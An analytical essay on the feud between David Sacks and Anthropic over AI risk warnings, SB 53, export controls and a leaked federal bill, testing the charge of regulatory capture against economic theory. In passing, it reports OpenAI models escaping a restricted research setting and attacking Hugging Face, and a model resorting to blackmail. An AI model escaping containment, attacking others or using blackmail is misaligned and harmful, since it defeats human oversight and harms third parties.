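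Sacks gave examples, which appear in *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reworded copy of a CNBC report. He cited Amodei's comparison of Trump to a feudal warlord, the company's op-eds against the moratorium and against parts of the administration's Middle East and chip-export policy, and its hiring of senior Biden officials. He also complained that Anthropic was telling the press it was being singled out when the administration had only voiced a policy disagreement.

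This defense has some merit. An official who criticizes a company on social media has not punished it, and at this point Anthropic still had its federal business. A company that publishes op-eds against the White House's plans should expect the White House to respond. But the warlord remark and the Biden hires have nothing to do with policy, and Sacks put them on the list himself. There was also some evidence that Anthropic had less access than its rivals. The company confirmed to The Information that the White House had not invited Amodei to the September dinner for technology executives.

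Many of Clark's defenders began by saying that he meant it, and Mowshowitz collected several of their posts. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere", which carries some weight because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish an essay that would sound so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it. This is a decent argument, since a lobbyist who wanted only a favorable law would probably have written about labels and thresholds, as Clark did the next time he addressed Sacks.

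Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He traced the quarrel to a real disagreement about where AI is heading. In Albergotti's account, Sacks sees steady improvement, a competitive market and systems that still fail at simple tasks and will need human supervision for a long time, so predictions of doom and mass unemployment look wrong to him. Clark, who works near some of the leading researchers, thinks it's too early to dismiss those predictions, because AI may learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. If Albergotti is right, each man has a coherent reason to think the other's policy is dangerous.

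Some critics accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried and criticized them for building AI anyway. Keith Rabois, a technology investor whose husband works in the administration, wrote that if Anthropic believed its own rhetoric, it could shut down and then lobby. Albergotti reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, believes Anthropic's people are genuinely concerned but make building AI seem acceptable for everyone else by doing it themselves.

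Sacks also faced questions about hypocrisy. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) questioned whether he could fairly accuse anyone of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* gave the example of a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. In July, it had raised $22 million from Craft Ventures, Sacks's investment firm, and the press release described the firm as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks".

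Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the AI action plan, made a more careful case against the AI safety movement. He shared one of Sacks's posts and warned of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He thought the movement had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence.

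Krishnan's best points were about how AI safety organizations reach their conclusions. He granted that many do good technical work, but asked how many of their employees put the chance that AI leads to disaster, or p(doom), below 10%. If an organization hires only people who are already alarmed, outsiders have less reason to trust its findings. He also asked why the same few philanthropies paid for most forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Krishnan also imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search algorithm could help people make biological weapons, and concluding that search engines threatened humanity. He argued that such caution could have stopped useful technology and handed it to America's adversaries.

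Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, while many people were doing so about AI, some of whom had started worrying long before the technology existed. He also thought that people who put the risk below 10% would seldom want to work on preventing it. That explains the pattern Krishnan noticed, but Mowshowitz thereby partly conceded the point, since it means that these organizations mostly contain people who already agree. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was annoyed by Sacks's post, conceded more, accepting that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of the probability of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise.

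By the end of the week the argument had spread beyond Anthropic. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported for TechCrunch that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately questioned the motives of some safety advocates. AI safety groups told Zeff they saw the comments from Sacks and OpenAI as an attempt to intimidate critics, though their account doesn't establish that anyone fell silent.

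### October 20: Hoffman and "Woke AI"

On Monday, October 20, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and grouped it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies "trying to deploy AI the right way". He wrote that other labs were disregarding safety and mentioned "bots that sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent jab at Elon Musk's xAI. According to Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025), Hoffman also disclosed that Greylock, the venture firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic. He was also an early investor in OpenAI and still held shares.

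Hoffman's endorsement may have done Anthropic more harm than good. He is a major Democratic donor, and Sacks immediately called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Sacks wrote that the endorsement was all anyone needed to know about Anthropic. Musk replied, "Indeed." Hoffman said that Sacks evidently hadn't read the post, and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for a professional conversation.

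Sacks then gave his third account in a week of what was wrong with Anthropic, writing that the "real issue" was its "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took this as a reference to Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53.

The phrase misdescribes SB 53, which is about safety protocols and whistleblowers rather than the political slant of a chatbot's answers. Sacks would have had a better case against the moratorium's opponents in general, since defeating it left states free to pass laws on bias too. But he would still have needed evidence that Anthropic wanted such laws, and the quoted posts contain none.

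The change in Sacks's objections matters for deciding what Anthropic was being punished for. He objected to its warnings on October 14, its disloyalty on October 16 and its supposed progressive politics on October 20. Only the first objection was about catastrophic-risk talk. "Woke" was also a more dangerous label for a government supplier than "fear-mongering", because Trump's July order let agencies refuse to buy a model for being ideologically biased. No rule let them refuse one because the developer's co-founder had expressed fear about AI.

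### October 21: Amodei's statement

On October 21, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he was responding to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances". He did not mention Sacks, Clark or Clark's essay, but he answered nearly everything Sacks had said over the previous week.

| Accusation | Amodei's answer |
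| --- | --- |
| Anthropic sets itself up as a foe of the administration | It sells to the government, attends administration events and praised the AI action plan |
| It hired senior Biden officials | Every major AI company hires from both parties, and Anthropic's advisory council includes former senior Trump officials |
| It drives state regulation | It prefers a federal standard, but Congress is too slow |
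| It damages startups | SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic customers |
| It promotes woke AI | Two outside studies found no special bias in its models |
| It spreads fear | No direct answer |

Much of the statement describes Anthropic's cooperation with the government. In July the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to build prototypes for national security. Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir. Amodei had attended a summit on AI and energy in Pennsylvania, where he and Trump had "a good conversation about US leadership in AI". Other Anthropic executives had gone to White House events on health care and education.

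Amodei was reminding officials of Anthropic's past cooperation rather than offering new concessions. The defense agreement, the summit and the company's praise for the action plan all predated Clark's essay, and Gizmodo noted that the White House had itself cited that praise as evidence of support for the plan.

Amodei began his reply by strongly agreeing with recent comments by Vice President Vance. Near the end, he quoted Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the aim should be to get as much of the benefit and as little of the harm as possible. "That perfectly captures our view," Amodei wrote. Nolan saw this as turning Vance's words against Sacks. The choice was clever, but the remark is so general that Sacks and Clark could both have agreed with it. Amodei didn't mention the doubts Vance had raised in Paris about companies that ask for safety rules.

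He made no concessions on policy. He defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, pointing to the Senate's near-unanimous vote against it. He also defended the company's support for SB 53, arguing that "AI is moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act", and added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies.

Amodei wrote that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", not one state law. He cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, in support, and said that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which cost it significant revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* described this hard line as "closely following Trump's policy". That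 seems mistaken, because Amodei had recently criticized the administration's handling of chip exports and urged stricter controls. The passage reads better as a criticism of White House policy, made by citing Republicans.

He played down how much the two sides disagreed. He wrote that Anthropic had objected to "a single proposed amendment" in Trump's tax bill, which is accurate but leaves out the months of lobbying that had angered White House staff. He didn't mention the dispute over exporting chips to the Gulf or the limits on using Claude for surveillance. The closest he came to mentioning those limits was a line about "products we will not build and risks we will not take".

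### The evidence on political bias

Amodei cited two outside studies to answer the "woke" charge. In January 2025, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than models from most other major providers. In May, a Stanford study found that users considered many other companies' models more biased than Anthropic's. He also pointed to the system cards for two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which he said showed rapid progress toward political neutrality.

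The Manhattan Institute study is the most useful of these because the institute had no reason to flatter Anthropic, but it tested a model that Anthropic had since replaced. The Stanford researchers measured the slant that users perceived, which may differ from a model's actual slant, and Anthropic wrote the system cards itself. The evidence is good enough to support Amodei's claim that there was no reason to single out Anthropic. It isn't good enough to show that Claude was neutral, but he didn't claim that. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported him as saying that Claude's outputs had "no detectable bias", but he wrote that no model from any provider is fully balanced in every reply. On November 14, Fortune reported that Anthropic had given its latest model a score of 94% for political "even-handedness".

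These studies also address only half of Sacks's accusation, which was that Anthropic was using state law to bring in woke AI. Testing Claude's answers can't show what laws the company wants. Amodei's account of SB 53 is the better reply to that part of the accusation.

Amodei wrote that bias persists because models learn from their training data in ways that researchers don't yet understand well, and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". Much the same problem had frightened Clark, but Amodei used it as a reason not to blame Anthropic when Claude sounds partisan.

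### A retreat, or an answer to the charges?

Amodei did not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "misaligned" in his statement, or mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. "Safety" appears once, in the description of what SB 53 requires companies to publish. "Alignment", which AI researchers use for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, appears in a heading about Anthropic's alignment with the Trump administration.

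Several journalists thought Amodei had backed down, at least in tone. 404 Media wrote that he "directly grovels to Trump" and was clearly trying to calm investors. The claim about investors fits a paragraph in which he boasted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The Decoder wrote that he had gone "out of his way" to reassure the president.

Axios judged that Anthropic was "staying true to the positions it has held all along", although the public quarrel was pushing it into damage control. Before the statement came out, Mowshowitz had similarly written that Clark's friendly reply to Sacks was nothing new, because Anthropic had always been conciliatory toward officials and had supported only light rules aimed at the largest developers.

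Axios is right on policy. Anthropic still opposed the moratorium, supported SB 53 and wanted tighter chip controls, and it said so to an administration that disagreed on all three. If Anthropic had been trying to surrender, it would have dropped at least one of these positions.

The absence of "catastrophic" and "existential" from Amodei's reply is weaker evidence that he was holding back than it seems. Clark's essay doesn't use those words either, and readers didn't think he was holding back. Amodei was also answering accusations about hiring, startups and political bias, and discussing human extinction would have done little to rebut them. Anthropic had already answered Sacks in the same way early in the quarrel, in Clark's X thread about thresholds and product labels.

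In his New York Times essay in June, Amodei had argued against the moratorium using the example of a model that resorted to blackmail. In October he defended the same position without giving any example of what AI might do. He justified SB 53 on the grounds that Congress was slow and the law exempted small companies, but he did not explain what danger the law was meant to reduce.

Amodei also didn't rebut the accusation of fear-mongering, which was the first thing Sacks had said and his only charge aimed directly at warnings about AI. Clark had given his talk because, in his words, "it's time to be clear about what I think", and in the essay he had quoted Amodei as saying "There's very little time now." Amodei's reply, eight days after Clark published the talk, was much less clear. He promised to speak "honestly about risks and benefits", but he didn't say that he shared Clark's fears or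 that they were reasonable.

Sacks's attack probably affected how Amodei wrote. He publicly defended Anthropic's loyalty and politics, which the company would otherwise have had little reason to do, and he left out the danger of AI. But one statement, written for officials and investors during a quarrel, can't establish that Anthropic's leaders had become afraid to warn people, and Clark's essay stayed on his website.

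Sacks broadened his attack after Anthropic's reply. In October he had accused the company of spreading fear to win favorable rules. By November 10, Fortune (2025) reported, he was arguing that the public's distrust of AI wasn't organic and blaming it on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He described a $1 billion campaign by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into research on AI risk. He named two donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

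## Is the charge of regulatory capture right?

Sacks's charge could be right even if Anthropic's leaders believe every warning they give. Anthropic is a large company with lawyers, safety researchers and policy staff, and it already publishes much of what a safety law would require. New rules would cost it little, while a smaller rival might have to hire people it can't afford. Frightened voters would want more rules, and officials who don't understand the technology would ask the company to help write them. The warnings could then make Anthropic richer whether or not anyone intended that.

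### Where the idea comes from

The theory behind the charge owes most to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit". In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although it has become closely identified with the idea.

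Stigler thought that an established industry would usually rather have the government keep out competitors than give it subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the subsidies. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also looked at truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't affect how much it damages the road, so the limit looks like protection for the railroads.

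Stigler's claim is too sweeping. ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman. A rule can make people safer on balance and still favor large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which costs large companies proportionally less than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. On this view, showing that a safety rule helps big companies doesn't prove it's a bad rule.

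In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a single firm can gain from a rule that also costs it money. They imagined a dominant firm with small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm profits if the price rises more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless" to the firm that wanted it.

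If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, their model implies that:

Price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ [(1 − *m*) × *s*])

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The letter *m* stands for the dominant firm's market share, *d* measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and *s* measures how strongly rivals expand production in response to the higher price. If the dominant firm has half the market and *d* and *s* are both 1, the price rises by a third of the increase in rivals' marginal cost. A rule that costs rivals an extra $3 per unit would then raise the price by $1, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule costs it less than $1 per unit.

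Writing a safety report costs an AI company about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the report adds a fixed cost and doesn't change marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost can still help the dominant firm, but mainly by making some rivals quit or deterring others from entering. Anyone who says that disclosure rules enrich Anthropic should therefore point to companies that the rules would keep out of the market.

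In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, observed that Baptists support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers support the same laws because they sell alcohol illegally when the bars are shut. The Baptists provide the moral argument for a law that the bootleggers profit from. The Baptists are sincere, and the theory works better if they are. Anthropic's critics are in effect accusing it of playing both roles, by making the moral argument for regulation and standing to profit from it.

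If the charge is right, we would expect the rules Anthropic supports to burden its rivals more than itself, and to benefit Anthropic through, for example, fewer competitors or higher prices. If Anthropic uses fear as a tool, we would also expect its warnings to come when it has a commercial need for them.

### SB 53 as a test

SB 53 is a fair place to start, since Anthropic had publicly endorsed it.

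The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement that violates the law, or breaks its own framework, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

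Amodei's October 2025 defense of the law, that it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, was incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report giving a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A start-up could have to publish this report if it trained a model above the computing threshold, although few start-ups can afford to train one that large.

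To see how the revenue threshold changes the burden, suppose each company subject to the large-developer duties spends $5 million a year complying with them. This figure is illustrative, not an estimate of SB 53's actual costs.

| Hypothetical developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the large-developer duties | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up below the threshold | $20 million | $0 | 0% |
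| The same start-up, if the law had no threshold | $20 million | $5 million | 25% |
| Company just over the threshold | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Company with Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025 | $7 billion | $5 million | about 0.07% |

The last two rows support Sacks. The same duties are fourteen times as great a burden for a company just over the threshold as for one the size of Anthropic. A growing company would also face a $5 million cost as soon as it crossed the $500 million threshold.

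But the first two rows matter more to his complaint that Anthropic was damaging startups. A law designed to keep small competitors out would have no revenue threshold, or a very low one. California put the heaviest burden on the biggest companies, the opposite of what Texas did with its trucks. The competitors that the law still covers include Google, whose revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the same fixed cost would be a smaller share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. A company with $500 million in sales is unlikely to give up on AI over even a cost of 1% of revenue, since training the models costs so much more.

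Stigler would not have taken the exemption as strong evidence against capture. He expected small firms to get favorable terms from any political process, because they have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, and he still thought the quotas served the industry. So an exemption for start-ups could be a concession needed to pass a law that big companies want.

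The charge of regulatory capture is hard to apply to SB 53 because most of the industry's lobbyists didn't want the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter alongside labor, civil-society and AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and three other business associations, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, according to the analysis. Still, established companies that expected the law to protect them from competition would have had little reason to side with its opponents.

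The industry did get much of what it wanted, but in a different way. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. This also counts as regulatory capture, but it is the reverse of what Sacks alleged, and the companies that lobbied to weaken the law were not the ones he attacked.

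SB 53 also gave Anthropic little obvious financial gain. The best argument to the contrary is that Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law cost it almost nothing while requiring its rivals to publish them too. That fits Salop and Scheffman's example of the costless standard. But OpenAI and Google already published similar frameworks, so the law could hurt few large competitors.

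### What the critics can reply

Someone who shares Sacks's view can accept all this about SB 53 and still worry about what follows it, because thresholds can be lowered. From 2027, California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend whether to change them. The legislature would still have to act, but a company below the $500 million threshold would be relying on politicians not to lower it.

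SB 53's computing threshold probably already excludes some of the most capable models of 2026 from the law's definition of a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. If California lowers the threshold to cover the models it now misses, the law will also cover developers with far less money. Developers below the law's revenue line would still be exempt from the heaviest duties, but they would have to publish transparency reports.

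Compliance costs can also add up across states. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of their own, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If ten states each imposed separate duties costing $5 million, the company with $500 million in revenue would pay 10% of it, while the $7 billion company would pay about 0.7%. The extra cost would be much smaller if one framework satisfied several states at once, as it might. The possibility of duplicated costs is the best argument for a single federal standard, which Anthropic says it wants too.

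The most serious worry is about licensing or compulsory testing before release, especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company like Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so it can add a filter or withdraw a model if a tester finds a problem. An open-weight developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, so a cautious regulator would want more evidence before approving a release. Open-weight developers may also earn nothing directly from a model they give away, which makes the cost of testing harder to recover. The same testing rule could therefore hurt Anthropic's open-weight competitors far more than Anthropic.

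Export controls on AI chips also fit the theory better than SB 53 does. The tighter controls Anthropic asks for would hurt Chinese developers that compete with it, as well as chipmakers such as Nvidia. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) argued more broadly that Anthropic had promoted federal restrictions that could disadvantage competitors and had cast suspicion on open-weight models. Anthropic would probably benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But hawkish Republican senators want the same controls for national-security reasons, so Anthropic's benefit is a weak argument against the controls.

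### From disclosure to a "DMV for AI"

In 2025 Anthropic was mostly asking for disclosure. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI policy, together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. He wanted the government to "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. This is much closer than disclosure was to the control over entry that Stigler described, and it made Sacks's charge more plausible than when he first posted it.

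The argument resumed in August on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei believed Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the accusation of regulatory capture, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, replied that the story was "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. Baker's story is weak evidence because it is secondhand and he didn't name his sources.

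Amodei answered the economic argument in a post on X. He wrote that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as capture, while many other people see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and rules that apply only to the most capable models. He also wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing "the specific risks that they bring".

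Sacks replied that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that China would not impose the same delays on itself. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

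Amodei has the stronger argument on small companies, because a revenue or capability exemption would spare most of them the wait. He is less convincing on open-weight models. He didn't explain in the post what "addressing the specific risks" would involve, and if it meant showing that nobody could misuse a downloaded copy, no open-weight developer could comply. Sacks is right that delay does real harm, since a few months is a long time in AI. But the rules would delay Anthropic's own releases first, as its models are among the most capable. Anthropic would benefit only if it gained more from its rivals' delays than it lost from its own, and Sacks didn't show that it would.

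Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided mostly with Amodei. He granted that big restaurant chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a bit generous to Amodei, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Amodei accepts that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI. Losing even one or two competitors to regulation would also matter more in AI than in the restaurant business, because AI already has so few leading companies.

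### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. Safety advocates were furious because the bill was so weak. If Sacks's theory were right, one would expect the bill to contain strict requirements that only a rich company could meet.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. But under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

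To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft bill would also override state frontier laws, including SB 53, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

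Hashim thought some parts were better than the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on company security, models escaping containment and AI systems that automate AI research. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors circulated a draft in June, one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

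*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive within days, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to revise the bill. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". He also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because a few of its ideas were too new to draft as legislation. This did not persuade Mowshowitz (2026), who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, and that this bill suggested Anthropic would settle for far too little.

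The draft is strong evidence against the charge as Sacks made it. A private document is a better guide to what a company wants than its speeches are, and this one proposed light rules that a smaller rival could meet cheaply. It would also have eliminated the state laws that Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting.

The proposal is also the best evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests when it writes rules. In June Amodei had asked for a government that could block dangerous models, but by October his company was proposing to make that very difficult. If regulators must win in court before they can block a model, Anthropic has less to fear from them, and so does every other frontier developer. The proposal would probably hurt the public, which would depend on a slower and weaker safeguard, rather than Anthropic's competitors.

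Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and trying to protect itself, which is a plausible explanation for the change. By then the administration had blacklisted Anthropic at the Pentagon and temporarily restricted foreign access to one of its models, so the company had good reason to distrust officials with wide discretion. If Hashim is right, the administration's treatment of Anthropic produced a weaker safety bill, a political cost to the public as well as the company. But Anthropic would also have had ordinary business reasons to want this protection, and we can't tell from the draft which mattered more.

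### False, insincere or profitable?

People who call the warnings "hype" or "fear-mongering" often treat three separate claims as one: that the warnings are false, that Anthropic doesn't believe them, and that Anthropic makes money from them. Each claim needs different evidence. A company can profit from a true warning, as a smoke-alarm maker does, and people can sincerely believe something false.

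Anthropic's motives have no bearing on whether the warnings about AI are false. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported in July that one security specialist considered Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI "pure hype". That is harder to maintain as a general claim now that OpenAI, which gains nothing from making Anthropic look right, has lost control of some of its own models. As Kahn reported, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted research setting that same month and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

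Outsiders will find it harder to check whether AI is speeding up its own development, as Clark described in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this was happening inside the company. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and readers can't judge it for themselves. Even proof that AI was accelerating research wouldn't establish that AI will kill enormous numbers of people, which is the claim critics most want defended.

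The claim that Anthropic's leaders are insincere has the least support. In 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed and long before it had a product to sell, Amodei and Clark were writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The leaked bill is the best evidence for the claim, since one might expect people who truly feared a catastrophe to ask for more. But the bill also contained provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, which would be odd to include if its drafters thought the dangers were imaginary.

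The timing of the warnings doesn't settle whether the charge is right either. In The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, Kate Aronoff noted that Amodei's June 2026 essay appeared soon after news that Anthropic was nearing a $1 trillion valuation ahead of its stock-market listing. She thought that he, like every chief executive, wanted "to write his own rules". Her suspicion is reasonable, but a company that constantly raises money and releases models will nearly always be close to some commercial event. A fair test would compare how often its leaders give warnings just before such events with how often they do at other times.

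The remaining claim is that the warnings are profitable. In April 2026 Sacks argued that Anthropic used fear as marketing. This charge is separate from regulatory capture, because the marketing would work even if no government passed a rule. If a company says that its model is dangerously good at hacking, customers take that to mean the model is very good. Crilly wrote that Anthropic was presenting itself as the responsible company, the only one people could trust, which could also help it sell to cautious businesses.

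Some of Anthropic's other critics think the warnings are terrible for business. Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers. Both complaints could be true if the warnings help Anthropic and hurt the rest of the industry, but showing that would require evidence that customers chose Claude because the warnings impressed them. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, attributed Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 partly to strong demand for its coding tools, which programmers can test for themselves.

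## November 2025 to September 2026: attempted repair, the Pentagon break and the courts

While Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI, Anthropic was trying to repair its relationship with the White House. Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington on December 4, 2025 (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). A company spokesperson called the meetings "productive and substantive" and stressed that it was important for America and its allies to win the AI race, a goal Anthropic shared with Trump.

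Two days earlier, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, had taken a similar line before a Senate subcommittee. He was one of the former Biden officials whose hiring had annoyed the White House. In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he faulted the Biden administration for not acting quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead in AI. He praised Trump's first-term limits on chipmaking equipment and his plan to spread American AI around the world. His main point was that advanced chips were the most important thing the US could deny China. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best.

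Hawks in both parties already feared Chinese AI, so this was a safer subject than models that resist human control. But Chhabra still gave Anthropic's unwelcome policy advice. He urged the administration not to let China buy chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and compared loosening export controls to Bill Clinton's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced he would allow H200 sales.

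Anthropic did no better on state law. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. But Trump was now using lawsuits and funding to pursue limits on state AI laws that the Senate had refused to enact.

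### January 2026: a return to open warning

In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers he had left out of his October statement. He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have to ask whether this "country of geniuses" was hostile, whether terrorists could use it to kill on a huge scale, and whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world in ways nobody had foreseen.

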